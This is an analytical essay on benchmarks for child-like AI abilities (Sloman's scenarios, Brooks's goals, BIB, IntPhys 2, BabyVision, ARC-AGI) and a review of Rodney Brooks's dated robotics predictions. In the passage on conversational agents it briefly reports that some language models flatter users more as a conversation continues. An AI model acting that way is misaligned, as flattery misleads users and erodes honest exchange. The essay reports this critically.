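Developers may also get around the shortage of touch data. A robot could learn what a bottle is for, and roughly how to approach it, from millions of videos, then learn how tightly to grip from far less practice with its own sensors. π0.5 shows that this division can work for moving around a home, since only a small share of its training data came from the robots it would control. A few hundred hours of driving and grasping cover much of what a wheeled robot with simple grippers can do. It is less clear that the approach would work for a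 hand with several jointed fingers, because such a hand can touch an object in far more ways and each robot's sensors produce different signals.

Better touch would help the remote operators too. A person who controls a robot without feeling what it touches will tend to record slow, cautious demonstrations, and a network that imitates them will also be slow and cautious. The kind of practice π\*0.6 uses could improve on the demonstrations if the robot can detect what went wrong. A dropped plate is easy to detect with a camera, but a tap that is not quite closed may look the same as a closed one.

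## Tests built on what young children can do

Adults are hard to use as a standard for everyday abilities, because most of what they do mixes basic skills with schooling, work experience and local custom. Young children have had little exposure to the last three but can already find a hidden toy, follow a conversation and guess what somebody is reaching for, so a lack of education doesn't explain a machine's failure to do these things.

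In the 1950 paper that introduced the Turing test, Turing suggested simulating a child's mind and then teaching it, instead of simulating an adult's. Half a century later, a British initiative to find long-term goals for computing research received a similar proposal, Grand Challenge 5, on the "Architecture of Brain and Mind". Part of the plan was to design increasingly human-like robots with many of the abilities of a child aged two to five.

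Sloman's *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project* explains the choice of age. A child of four or five can still grow up into almost any human culture, so its mind must be very general, whereas an adult's has been shaped by the habits of one culture. A newborn is even less specialised, but it is hard to see what is going on in its mind. Sloman thought researchers would learn more by first working out what kind of mind a five-year-old has, then inferring what a newborn must start with to develop that kind of mind.

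To measure progress, he proposed hundreds or even thousands of short scenarios, ordered roughly by difficulty. In one series, a child wants a box from a high shelf. At first the child only has to climb a ladder that is already in place. Later the ladder is too far to one side, on the floor across the room, or in pieces. In another version, the rungs fit loosely, and the child should refuse to climb and explain why.

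Many scenarios also include questions. A child asked why he is climbing the ladder should answer something like "To get the box". "To increase my height above the floor" is accurate but misses the point of the question. Sloman thought any single score would be misleading for such varied abilities. He did not claim that anyone could build a convincing replica of a child within a few decades.

### Brooks's four goals

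Rodney Brooks also uses children's abilities as a standard for AI, but he objects to tests. When he headed MIT's AI laboratory, he already hoped for a robot with the dexterity of a six-year-old and the object recognition of a toddler, as Spinney reported in *Artificial Intelligence Marches Forward*. *Steps Toward Super Intelligence IV, Things to Work on Now* describes the four goals he had by 2018.

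| Age | Ability | Some of Brooks's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Object recognition | Recognising an oddly shaped chair; judging whether a rock would do as a seat; learning what a giraffe is from one picture |
| 4 | Language | Taking turns; following many minutes of talk; coping with strong accents, whispers and nonsense |
| 6 | Manual dexterity | Tying shoelaces; eating with chopsticks; getting dressed; picking up a cat safely |
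| 8 | Social understanding | Knowing that other people can want different things and believe something false |

Brooks once demonstrated the first goal during a public talk. He held up one of his keys and asked a two-year-old girl from the audience what it was. She had never seen that key before, but she answered, somewhat scornfully, "a key".

He wants informed people to judge a system after spending a lot of time with it and with children of the right age, and he gives no formal definition of the goals. His main reason for avoiding one is what happened to the Turing test, which led to contests that rewarded simple chatbots. He expects any specific target to attract competitions, which would produce groupthink and clever ways to exploit the rules. He also wants researchers to aim for competence, whereas a list of test items would measure performance.

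This fear is reasonable, but without a test, nobody has to admit that a system has reached a goal. Two informed people could spend a month with the same robot and disagree about whether it has reached the goal, and neither could show that it had improved since last year. Sloman's scenarios are a better compromise because they specify what the robot should do without reducing its performance to a number.

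Progress toward Brooks's goals has also been uneven. In 2018 he compared the four-year-old with the Amazon Echo and Google Home. Language models have since brought much of that goal within reach, at least in typed conversation. The six-year-old's dexterity is probably the furthest away, since household robots still struggle with tasks much simpler than tying shoelaces.

The eight-year-old's goal is harder to judge. Brooks describes the false-belief task, in which somebody sees a toy elephant in Box A and leaves the room. The experimenter then moves the elephant to Box B and asks a child where that person will look for it. A language model can give the right answer, Box A, but psychologists have described the task so often that the model may have learned the answer from their papers. Brooks's extended interaction would be a better check, since nobody can prepare a model for everything that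 comes up in a month.

### What surprises a baby

Psychologists have had to design tests for subjects who can't talk. Many of these tests concern core knowledge, the early grasp of objects, agents, number and space that developmental psychologists attribute to infants. Gunning (2018), in *Machine Common Sense Concept Paper*, lists three principles that children apply to objects: an object holds together, moves along a continuous path and starts to move only when something touches it. Some psychologists think the mind has separate systems for objects, agents, number and space, while others think these domains interact from birth.

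Researchers study what infants expect by measuring how long the infants look at events. In a method called violation of expectation, an infant first watches similar events several times. The researchers then show one event that fits the principle being tested and one that breaks it. If infants look longer at the event that breaks the principle, the researchers infer that it surprised the infants.

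Infants may look longer at something just because it is new, so a good experiment makes the surprising event look more familiar than the unsurprising one. In a 1998 study by the psychologist Amanda Woodward, infants of five and nine months watched a hand reach repeatedly for a ball on the left instead of a bear on the right. The toys then switched places. The infants looked longer when the hand reached left for the bear than when it reached right for the ball, even though the reach to the left was the more familiar movement. They had apparently expected the person to want the ball, wherever it was.

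Researchers can test some computer models in almost the same way, using prediction error instead of looking time. The model watches part of a video and predicts what comes next. Its surprise is

surprise = ‖*ŷ* − *y*‖

where *ŷ* is the prediction, *y* is what actually happens and the bars stand for the distance between them. The model passes an item if its surprise is greater for the impossible event than for the possible one, so guessing would give a score of 50%.

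Putting such experiments into words changes what they test. In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), researchers asked Google's language model LaMDA whether a car still existed when it drove behind a curtain. An infant has to see the car, keep it in mind and notice when something is wrong. LaMDA only had to answer a question about a scene that someone had already described as a car and a curtain.

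### DARPA's eighteen-month-old

DARPA's Machine Common Sense programme planned to test AI with experiments used to study infants. It aimed to build one system that would learn from experience, as a child does, how objects, people and places work, and another that would read the web and answer questions about everyday life. DARPA would judge the first system against what children can do by the age of 18 months. Gunning wrote that the lack of common sense was perhaps the biggest barrier between narrow AI and more general systems. Cyc, a 35-year project to write common sense down as logical rules, had not produced a generally useful service.

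Some of the programme's published results come from the Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB), which it funded. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) turned infant experiments into short animations of simple shapes moving around a grid. In its version of Woodward's study, a shape moves eight times to the same one of two objects, which is always in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places. A model should rate a move to the old place as more surprising than a move to the old object.

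Gandhi and colleagues trained three neural networks on most of a set of 28,000 episodes, then tested them. When the objects were swapped, two of the networks scored 48.3% and 47.6%, no better than guessing. They usually predicted that the shape would go to the closer object. The third scored 26.3%, well below chance, because it had learned to expect the shape to go to the same place, rather than to the same object.

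Other scores overstated the networks' abilities. The networks scored about 99% at predicting that a shape would take an efficient route instead of an inefficient one that took the same time. But two of the three predicted efficiency even from a shape that had been taking pointless detours. In another task, a shape sometimes needed a key to remove a barrier. The networks scored about 99% when there was no barrier and between 47% and 63% when one blocked the way, apparently because they predicted that the shape would go straight to its goal. Their average scores for this task were 67% to 80%, which would have hidden this error.

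The 2021 study had no infant scores, but several of the same researchers later tested 11-month-olds on the benchmark. *Commonsense Psychology in Human Infants and Machines* (2023) reports that the infants expected agents to pursue objects rather than locations and to move efficiently. The neural networks did not reproduce the infants' knowledge.

A different kind of program does better, according to *Solving the Baby Intuitions Benchmark with a Hierarchically Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2022). Such a program treats an agent's movements as evidence about its goal:

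P(goal | path) ∝ P(path | goal) × P(goal)

A direct path to the ball is likely if the agent wants the ball and unlikely if it wants the bear, so eight direct paths to the ball leave little doubt that it wants the ball. The result suggests that the task is not especially difficult for a machine that starts with the right assumptions. But people gave the program the assumption that agents pursue goals efficiently, so a high score doesn't show that it could discover such a principle itself. The program is also a narrow AI.

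DARPA wanted a system that would learn these things for itself, but the evidence suggests that none had done so by 2024. In *Bootstrapping Developmental AIs*, Stefik and Price (2024) reviewed robots that start with a few innate abilities and learn the rest from the world, and concluded that their abilities did not yet surpass those of children before the toddler stage. A toddler might see that his father's arms are full of parcels, understand that his father wants to put them in the closet, and run to open the door. Meanwhile, language models had become good at answering questions about everyday life, which was roughly DARPA's other aim. Learning from text turned out to be easier than learning like an 18-month-old, as Moravec's paradox would suggest.

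### A ball and a brick

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model understands that objects persist, keep their shape, move continuously and cannot pass through each other. One item has four videos of a silver ball rolling down a path. In two of them, a brick stands in the way, so the ball should hit it and change direction, and rolling straight on is impossible. In the other two there is no brick, so rolling straight on is normal and a sudden turn is impossible.

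Each movement therefore appears once as possible and once as impossible. A model that has learned only that balls usually roll straight gets half the videos right, the same as guessing. To do better, it has to connect the movement with the brick.

Researchers built IntPhys 2 because some models had become very good at the original IntPhys, which used much simpler scenes. The new version has realistic lighting, moving cameras and objects that stay out of sight for longer.

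| System | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, held-out videos |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 48.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 56.1% |
| People | Not given | 92.4% |

V-JEPA's score fell from 98.3% to 54.7%. If the model had learned that objects persist, better lighting and a moving camera should not have reduced its score almost to chance. Limited memory may account for part of the drop, because these predictive models process only a short stretch of video at a time and cannot detect that an object is missing if it last appeared before that stretch.

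The human scores come from adults, with each answer decided by a majority vote of three people. These votes scored 96.4% on the main set of videos. If people's mistakes were independent, each person would have needed to be right only about 89% of the time to produce that score. The models also had an advantage, because the researchers chose the models' settings by trying many combinations. Correcting for either advantage would not come close to closing the gap between people and models. But these scores are from 2025, so they are poor evidence of what the best models can do now.

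### BabyVision

BabyVision tests newer models on 388 picture puzzles based on children's textbooks and visual development tests. In one puzzle, winding lines that cross each other connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins, and the model must say which item goes in which bin. The cup's line leads to the blue bin and the apple core's to the green one, but Gemini 3 Pro swapped them. It described the lines in words, turn by turn, and switched to the wrong line at a crossing.

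Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *BabyVision* that Gemini 3 Pro answered 49.7% of the puzzles correctly in January 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 34.4% and Claude 4.5 Opus 14.2%, compared with 94.1% for adults. On puzzles that required counting the blocks in a three-dimensional stack, no model scored above 20.5%, while the adults made no mistakes.

The paper claims that even three-year-olds solve such puzzles effortlessly, but the evidence for this is thin. Sixteen adults, all with university degrees, completed the full set. The children, 20 each at ages 3, 6, 10 and 12, came from a single school and did only 20 of the puzzles. On those 20, Gemini scored above the average three-year-old and about 20 points below the average six-year-old. Some puzzles in the full set were not easy even for the adults, who got 80% on finding identical patterns and 78% on unfolding cubes, so it is hard to believe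 that a three-year-old would find them effortless.

By November 2026 the scores were much higher, at least when the models had help examining the pictures. In *ResVision*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four recent models, first on the pictures as given and then with software that enlarged detailed pictures and let the models zoom in on parts of them.

| Model | Picture as given | With resizing and zoom |
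|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 55.1% | 80.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 47.2% | 77.8% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40.5% | 68.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5% | 59.4% |

The software involved no extra training and added nothing to the pictures. It helped because fine details can be lost when a model turns the patches of a picture into tokens, and the language model may have difficulty using even the details that remain.

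Zhan and colleagues demonstrated this second problem with strips of 6 to 20 objects, each strip ten tokens wide. Qwen almost always counted correctly when there were fewer objects than tokens, but it was right only 27% of the time with ten objects and always wrong with more than ten. A simple classifier could recover the exact number of objects from Qwen's tokens every time, so even when Qwen miscounted, the information had reached the model but it couldn't use it to count.

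Zooming in also had a drawback, because a model that saw only the enlarged detail often couldn't tell where it belonged in the whole scene. Qwen located such details correctly 72% of the time when it also had the complete picture and 40–58% of the time when it didn't, so the software always supplied both.

These results weaken the original explanation that models fail because they turn pictures into words. That may well be what went wrong with the bins, but Kimi K3 gained more than 25 points, which means that many failures had more to do with how the model received the picture. A child who leans closer to a page gets similar help. Kimi K3 still scored 13 points below the adults, and the study did not include the strongest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

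### Chollet's puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, wanted to measure how well a system adapts to something new. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. In a much simplified form, for a given level of skill,

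intelligence ∝ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)]

Suppose two programs both solve 80% of a set of puzzles, one after seeing three examples and the other after practising on a million similar puzzles. They are equally skilled, but the first is far more intelligent by this definition.

Chollet published a set of puzzles with the paper, now called ARC-AGI-1. To make the comparison with people fair, he tried to ensure that they required only core knowledge, such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. This is a pair from one of the public puzzles, with G for green, Y for yellow and dots for black:

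```
Before            After
. . . . . .       . . . . . .
. . G . . .       . . G . . .
. G . G . .       . G Y G . .
. . G . G .       . . G Y G .
. . . G . .       . . . G . .
. . . . . .       . . . . . .
```

The rule is to colour in any black area that green squares completely surround. The pair also shows that green squares touching only at their corners count as a closed wall. The solver then gets a new, larger grid and must produce the whole answer. Most people see the rule in seconds, but a program that has only learned to put yellow near the middle will fail, as will one that fills a shape with a gap in its side.

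The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and in June 2024 the best score was still about 34%. That month Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, worth more than $1 million. They argued that progress towards general AI had stalled because language models mostly retrieved and recombined what they had learned. They thought larger models would not be enough and the field needed new ideas.

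Six months later, a preliminary version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. Chollet acknowledged a genuine advance in adapting to new tasks but said o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He had arguably been right that a new idea was needed, since o3 generated long chains of reasoning before it answered. But o3 was still a language model, and the supposed stall had lasted only a few more months.

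The ARC Prize Foundation then made harder tests. ARC-AGI-2 uses the same kind of puzzle but combines several rules. At least two people solved each puzzle within two attempts. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with game-like environments.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% (early o3, December 2024) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (o3, May 2025) | 92.5% (July 2026) |
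| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6, at the March 2026 release) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for every model. They depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people, so Astra's 62.7% is not the share of games it finished. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July, so the best score roughly doubled in under two months.

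### What a solved test shows

The low scores did not prove that language models were unable to work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. The high scores are harder to interpret, partly because the models may have been trained on similar items.

OpenAI had trained the early o3 on three-quarters of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, and the test puzzles were different, but it gave o3 experience that a person taking the test doesn't need. Developers can also write programs that generate any number of new puzzles in the same style. By Chollet's definition, such practice should count against a model, but a table of scores doesn't show how much practice each model has had. The same problem affects BIB, where the networks trained on thousands of episodes, while an infant probably needs only the eight animations at the start of each item.

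The right training can also make up for a model's small size. In *BabyVLM-V2*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapted the visual tests in the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of assessments for young children, into ten tasks for AI models. A small model they trained from scratch did better than GPT-4o on some of them. GPT-4o is far more capable in general, so a good score on a few child-level tasks is weak evidence of general ability.

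Researchers can check a high score by making a new test of the same ability, and scores have repeatedly collapsed when they did. V-JEPA nearly solved IntPhys but then failed IntPhys 2. Claude Opus 4.6 solved well over half of ARC-AGI-2 but scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3. Sceptics conclude that the models had learned the old tests rather than the abilities those tests were meant to measure.

This conclusion is only partly justified. Researchers usually build a new test because current models do well on the old one, and they tend to keep the kinds of item that models still fail. Models are therefore almost guaranteed to score low at launch, whether they lack something fundamental or just a few specific skills. How quickly scores improve afterwards is more informative. A fundamental gap should not close in 14 months, as the one on ARC-AGI-2 nearly did, unless developers found a way to train for that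 test in particular. Separating these explanations would require testing models on puzzles that no developer knew about and that nobody had chosen for being hard for machines.

Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be. ARC Prize first estimated that the early o3's score of 75.7% cost about $20 per puzzle, while a person would solve one for about $5. At the same rate, the version that used 172 times as much computation would have cost thousands of dollars per puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98% on the same test at $0.52 per puzzle, roughly a tenth of the human price. But the models' figures leave out training, which gives a model most of its experience. A low cost per puzzle therefore does not mean that the model learned efficiently.

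The tests also examine one ability at a time, while a child uses many at once. A language model can explain why a ladder with loose rungs is dangerous, and some robots can climb stairs. In Sloman's scenario, the same child has to put the ladder together, see and feel that the rungs are loose, decide not to climb and think of using glue or nails. ARC-AGI-3 and BabyVision don't test whether a machine could do all of that.

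## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

Rodney Brooks dislikes formal tests for child-like machines, but he has put dates on what robots and AI systems will do. On 1 January 2018, he published a list of predictions on his blog, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. People who argue that general AI is far off rarely say how far, so his list is an unusual chance to check a sceptic's forecasts against events.

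Brooks has worked in AI since 1976. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) notes that Brooks joined MIT's faculty in 1984, directed its AI laboratory from 1997 to 2003 and then led the new Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory until 2007. He also co-founded iRobot, which has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, and Rethink Robotics, which delivered thousands of robots with humanoid upper bodies to factories. Few people have as much experience of making robots work outside a laboratory. However, he has a stake in the debate, because his current company, Robust.AI, makes wheeled warehouse robots and may benefit if buyers doubt humanoids.

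### The list and its labels

Brooks dated his predictions with three labels: "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, and "not in my lifetime," which means not before 2050. Some predictions have both a "no earlier than" and a "by" date. When a reader asked whether the dates meant a 50% chance, Brooks replied that he was "100% sure" the events would not happen before his "no earlier than" dates.

To choose the dates, Brooks first asked how far a technology had already come. He considered it a long way off if nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, and only somewhat closer if prototypes existed. He was more hopeful about technologies that were already widely used and only needed improvement. He also allowed for slow adoption. Engineers defined a new addressing system for the internet, IPv6, in 1996, but 99% of traffic still used the old one in 2014. He admits that his method would have predicted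 universal adoption by about 2010.

The table shows the predictions about conversation, flexibility and everyday physical skill. The verdicts come from *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* and *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. In the second post, from late July 2026, Brooks settled several predictions early and retired his long tables.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | January 2026 | July 2026 |
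|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational agent that carries long-term context and doesn't easily fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory: no earlier than 2023; deployed: 2025 | "I was too optimistic" | No new comment |
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Very slow progress | Still open |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Laboratory: no earlier than 2026; expensive product: 2030; affordable product: 2035 | No laboratory demonstration | Still none; product dates "in real danger" |
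| Robot that helps the elderly physically with several tasks | No earlier than 2028 | No general solution in sight | Declared correct early |
| Robot that carries a package the last ten yards, from the vehicle to inside the front door | Laboratory: no earlier than 2025; deployed: 2028 | No demonstration | Declared correct early |
| AI system with a continuing existence at the level of a mouse | No earlier than 2030 | No new comment | Still open |
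| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | No new comment | Still open |
| Robot that understands its own existence, or people's, as a six-year-old understands people | Not in his lifetime | No new comment | Still open |

Brooks thinks elder care is hard for robots because they have to touch people. To help somebody out of bed, a robot must take part of their weight and respond when they reach for support. He argued in January 2026 that no current robot can sense and control forces well enough to do this safely, and that more training data will not solve the problem without better design and materials. In July he still knew of no robot that could repeatedly do even one of the tasks. He had also expected research funders to respond to ageing populations, but they did not.

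Brooks's standard for delivery robots is a nine-year-old, who can climb out of a van with a light package, go up stairs she has never seen and work an unfamiliar handle on a drop box. Small wheeled robots already deliver food, but Brooks doesn't count them because one person loads the food, the customer takes it out, and a remote operator can take over if the robot gets into difficulty. In 2018 a reader suggested Starship's delivery robots, and Brooks replied that they would be useful to many people but not to someone who could not carry a package up the front steps.

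By "continuing existence" he means that each day is different, whereas he thought the AI systems of 2018 repeated the same day. The dog entry is stranger, because its date is 18 years after the earliest date for dexterous hands. One reader objected that dogs' intelligence evolved many millions of years before human hands, so dogs should be easier. Moravec's explanation of his paradox would suggest the opposite, since it implies that older skills are harder to build. Brooks answered the reader that a "no earlier than" date doesn't fix the order of events, and that he expected more money to go into hands than into robot dogs.

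### The conversational agent

In 2018 Brooks expected the conversational agent to spread quickly once it worked, because millions of people already had a Google Home or Amazon Echo that could run it. The 2025 date for deployment has no label, so it is the only date in the table that looks like a plain estimate.

At the start of 2024, Brooks decided that half of the prediction had come true. People could talk to ChatGPT aloud, and it did not fall into recognisable patterns. But the only memory it could update was the text of the current conversation, a point Brooks (2025) repeated a year later. In January 2026 he concluded that he had been too optimistic. A language model would need some form of episodic memory (a record of particular events) and probably continuous updates to the model itself.

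The 2024 verdict is out of date, because many assistants can now recall what someone told them months earlier. Taken literally, the 2018 wording requires little more than this. On that reading, Brooks was roughly right and has graded himself too harshly.

Brooks's 2026 standard is higher. He now wants a coherent agent that talks as if it understands how people live, what they feel and what they expect. Current assistants don't do this reliably. They remember long interactions much less well than people do, and a conversation does not normally change the underlying network. But the 2018 prediction did not mention emotions or expectations, so part of the failure comes from him raising the standard afterwards.

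The half he accepted in 2024 may be the less secure one. Some language models flatter users more as a conversation continues, and the speech systems in Li and colleagues' Turing test were recognisable partly because they agreed and praised too much. A regular user could learn to spot these habits. They are much subtler than ELIZA's stock phrases, but Brooks never specified how recognisable a pattern had to be.

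He also suggested that the agent might have arrived on time, though with poorer language, if large language models had not come along. Little evidence supports this. The Alexa Prize teams spent years on other methods without producing such an agent.

### Finding the way around a home

Brooks's prediction about homes includes steps, clutter and narrow paths between furniture. He points out that by the age of four, children can walk into an unfamiliar house, climb its stairs and open doors with handles they have never seen. In January 2026 he knew of no home robot that could cope with both clutter and even a single step. Amazon's Astro and a vacuum cleaner from Matic navigated well but could not handle steps. He excluded small four-legged robots because their fast-moving legs are unsafe around children and the robots can do nothing useful once they arrive.

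In July, Brooks wrote that there had still been no laboratory demonstration. He dismissed the humanoid videos as theatre, filmed on sets with wide, clear walkways and nobody around. Two months later, Figure reported trials of Helix 2.5 in 30 rented homes.

Those trials address part of his complaint. The homes were real and new to the robot, and the living rooms had 13 to 15 toys scattered about, so there was at least some clutter. But Figure chose the toys and the chores, and toys on the floor are not the same as a hallway full of shoes and boxes.

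The evidence on steps is much weaker. A robot could meet all of Figure's published criteria for toys, towels and beds without climbing a step. Tau's cleaning robot had trouble with steps during a reporter's visit in San Francisco, even with a human operator in control. Figure's criteria also didn't require the robot to share a narrow passage with a child or let somebody past.

Brooks's July statement therefore still holds for the combination of steps, clutter and people, but his description of the homes as film sets no longer fits the best evidence. The 56% success rate isn't a clear measure of how well robots move around a home, because a robot may cross a room perfectly and then fail to smooth the duvet. In a better test, a robot would only have to reach named rooms on both floors of an occupied house, with some doors closed, and an outsider would choose the houses.

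Even a complete success in September would not have proved the laboratory date wrong, since Brooks had said "no earlier than 2026". It would matter more for the product dates. In his January 2025 review, Brooks proposed a rule that a robot needs at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to work 99.9% of the time, and another ten years for each further nine. As a formula, the best reliability to expect *t* years after the demonstration, once *t* is at least 10, is

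1 − 10^−(2 + *t*/10)

Brooks's rule gives 99.9% reliability after ten years and 99.99% after twenty. He thinks real work requires at least 99.99%. If a laboratory demonstration came at the end of 2026, his rule would put a product with that reliability around 2046. Yet his 2018 list left only four years between the demonstration and an expensive product. He didn't mention this mismatch in July 2026, when he said the product dates were in danger because there was still no laboratory demonstration.

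Brooks bases the rule on experience and gives no data for it. Towel folding gives it some support. The Berkeley robot folded 50 towels out of 50 in 2010, and 16 years later Gobano claimed 99.5% in a laundry, still short of the 99.9% that Brooks would allow after ten years. However, few people worked on towels for much of that time, so the period hardly counts as a decade of steady improvement.

A reader of Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) asked whether technology cycles were getting shorter, perhaps from 50 years to ten. Brooks replied that every generation wants to believe it lives at a special time. That may explain the idea's appeal, but it doesn't show that the idea is false. His essay has good examples of slow change, such as the decades between a self-driving car near Munich in 1987 and today's robotaxis. To answer the reader, he would have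 to compare how long recent and earlier technologies took.

### Hands beyond 2036

In March 2025 Brooks added five predictions for the decade to 1 January 2036. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in actual use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He also expects walking humanoids to remain too dangerous to stand near unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems.

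Brooks adds that today's robots are so far behind that their dexterity could improve markedly and still be pathetic. He has already seen progress with suction grippers, which have become much better at picking items out of jumbled piles. A soft cup adapts to the object's shape, so the robot mostly has to choose a good spot and switch on the suction, whereas a hand with fingers must keep adjusting its forces as the object moves.

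He thinks current training methods neglect this. They treat a robot as something that sees and reacts to the world, and are designed to remove the effects of its weight and momentum. He says the robot should instead learn to control those effects. This goes further than his complaint that companies collect video but not touch. He is confident, at least for the next ten years, that companies are collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing. He is less sure of his argument that learning may be the wrong approach altogether.

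Some recent reporting supports his view. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review found in October 2026 that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are very likely to fail outside their training data. It also reported that a newer Physical Intelligence model, π0.7, nearly managed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer without training on that task. The Economist's *Robots will have a staggering economic impact* is more hopeful, arguing that workable humanoids "do not look far off", though it acknowledges that robots still struggle to fold a bedsheet.

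In 2018 Brooks expected dexterous hands to be generally available by 2040, although he added "I hope!" If his new prediction is right and robots in use are still pathetic after 2036, developers will have less than four years to meet that date. Neither prediction has an agreed measure. When a reader asked how he would define a dexterous hand, Brooks joked that he would know one when he shook hands with it.

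### How much the scores prove

Brooks summed up his first eight years by saying that his predictions had held up pretty well but were a little too optimistic overall. This is an odd result for a list made mostly of "no earlier than" dates. If *T* is the year in which something happens and *y* is the year he named, his prediction is correct whenever

*T* ≥ *y*

A "no earlier than" prediction is also correct if the event never happens, so Brooks can be wrong only by underestimating how fast technology moves. He recognizes this in the case of his dates for people on Mars, which he now considers wildly optimistic but expects to mark "not wrong" when 2032 and 2036 arrive. When he calls himself too optimistic, he is judging the dates as estimates of when things would happen, although he labeled them as the earliest they could happen.

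He had a reason for choosing the labels. He wanted to counter executives and investors who expected new technology too soon, and he thought "no earlier than" dates would be easy to score. How much credit he deserves depends on what other people expected. The Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, is

(*p* − *x*)²

where *p* is the probability a forecaster gave an event, *x* is 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, and lower scores are better. Brooks gave a deployed delivery robot before 2028 a probability of 0. If none appears, he scores 0. Somebody who gave it 50% scores 0.25, so Brooks did much better. Somebody who gave it 2% scores 0.0004, which is practically as good.

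Other people were far too confident on some subjects. Brooks collected car executives' predictions from 2017 about self-driving vehicles, and none of those due by the end of 2024 had come true. Machine-learning researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as well as a shop employee by about 2022. In January 2026, according to Newsroom America, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, claimed that humanoids would match human ability that same year. Brooks's record looks good beside these, but someone who knew nothing about robots and rejected every promise would have done equally well, so his "no earlier than" dates are poor evidence of expertise.

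Predictions that give a range of years are riskier and therefore more informative. In 2018 Brooks wrote that the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. He counts large language models as this next big thing. They became famous around the start of 2023, and their key paper dates from 2017. He admits that he was lucky with the year and had no idea what the invention would be.

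It was still a good forecast, but he graded it generously. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, and large language models are such networks with even more layers. When a reader objected in 2018 that deep learning was not going away, Brooks replied that he meant only that the excitement would move to something else. He was right in that sense, but "beyond deep learning" suggests a bigger change.

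He is stricter about other people's claims. In January 2025 he introduced a verdict he calls "hemming and hawing", for cases where companies seem to have delivered what they promised but depend on hidden human help. His main example is the robotaxi company Waymo, which has remote staff advise cars that get stuck and pays other workers to close doors that passengers leave open. A Waymo spokesman told Hiltzik (2026) that the car's software is always in control and that staff only help it choose between possible routes.

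The distinction is useful because remote help hides what a machine can't do, as it does with household robots that need operators. But it gives Brooks a lot of freedom to decide what counts. One commenter on Hacker News, discussing his review *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025), complained that his standard was so vague that probably nothing Waymo did would satisfy it. In July 2026, Brooks partly met this objection by accepting remote help for one of his taxi predictions, that no such service would operate in 50 large US cities before 2028. Waymo was in five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so he expects to be right even on the easier definition.

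The other weakness is that Brooks judges his own predictions. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) described the yearly reviews as "self certifying the seriousness" of his predictions. The reviews are unusually open, since he keeps the original wording and explains his verdicts. But in July 2026 he declared the predictions on elder care and delivery correct about 18 months early, because he had seen no real progress in eight of the ten years. He will probably be proved right, but he didn't need to take the risk. His July table also gives 2021 as the earliest year for a limited driverless taxi service, whereas the 2018 post gave 2022. This is probably a copying mistake, which an independent record would catch.

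Another Hacker News commenter recommended a forecasting site such as Metaculus. In 2018, one of the people behind Metaculus had asked Brooks to turn his dates into probabilities so that others could compare their forecasts with his. This would have required him to decide in advance what counts as a dexterous hand or long-term context, and to say how likely he thought each event was after its earliest date.

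His tables also leave out a prediction that has aged badly. In the 2018 post, Brooks wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly be able to do all sorts of things that people can do, and that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". He gave no date, so he has never had to mark it right or wrong. His view still fits robots fairly well, since a machine that folds towels usually can't make a bed, but it fits language models poorly. By 2026, GPT-6 Astra could prove theorems, write software and operate a computer, which in 2018 would have taken at least three separate programs.

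## Does the record show that general AI is far off?

The contrast between language models and robots in Brooks's record also runs through the eight cases in the table.

| Case | Bar, and when somebody set it | Met by late 2026? | Pace once scores began to move | Main obstacles now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed Turing test | Judges pick the machine as the human at least half the time (1950) | Yes, in games of 5 and 15 minutes | About two years from clear failure to clear pass | Memory over hours; natural speech |
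| Alexa Prize | 20 minutes of engaging talk, rated 4.0 out of 5 (2016) | No, and the contest ended in 2023 | Winners' rating from judges rose by 0.11 in four years | Delays in speech; no repeat with newer models |
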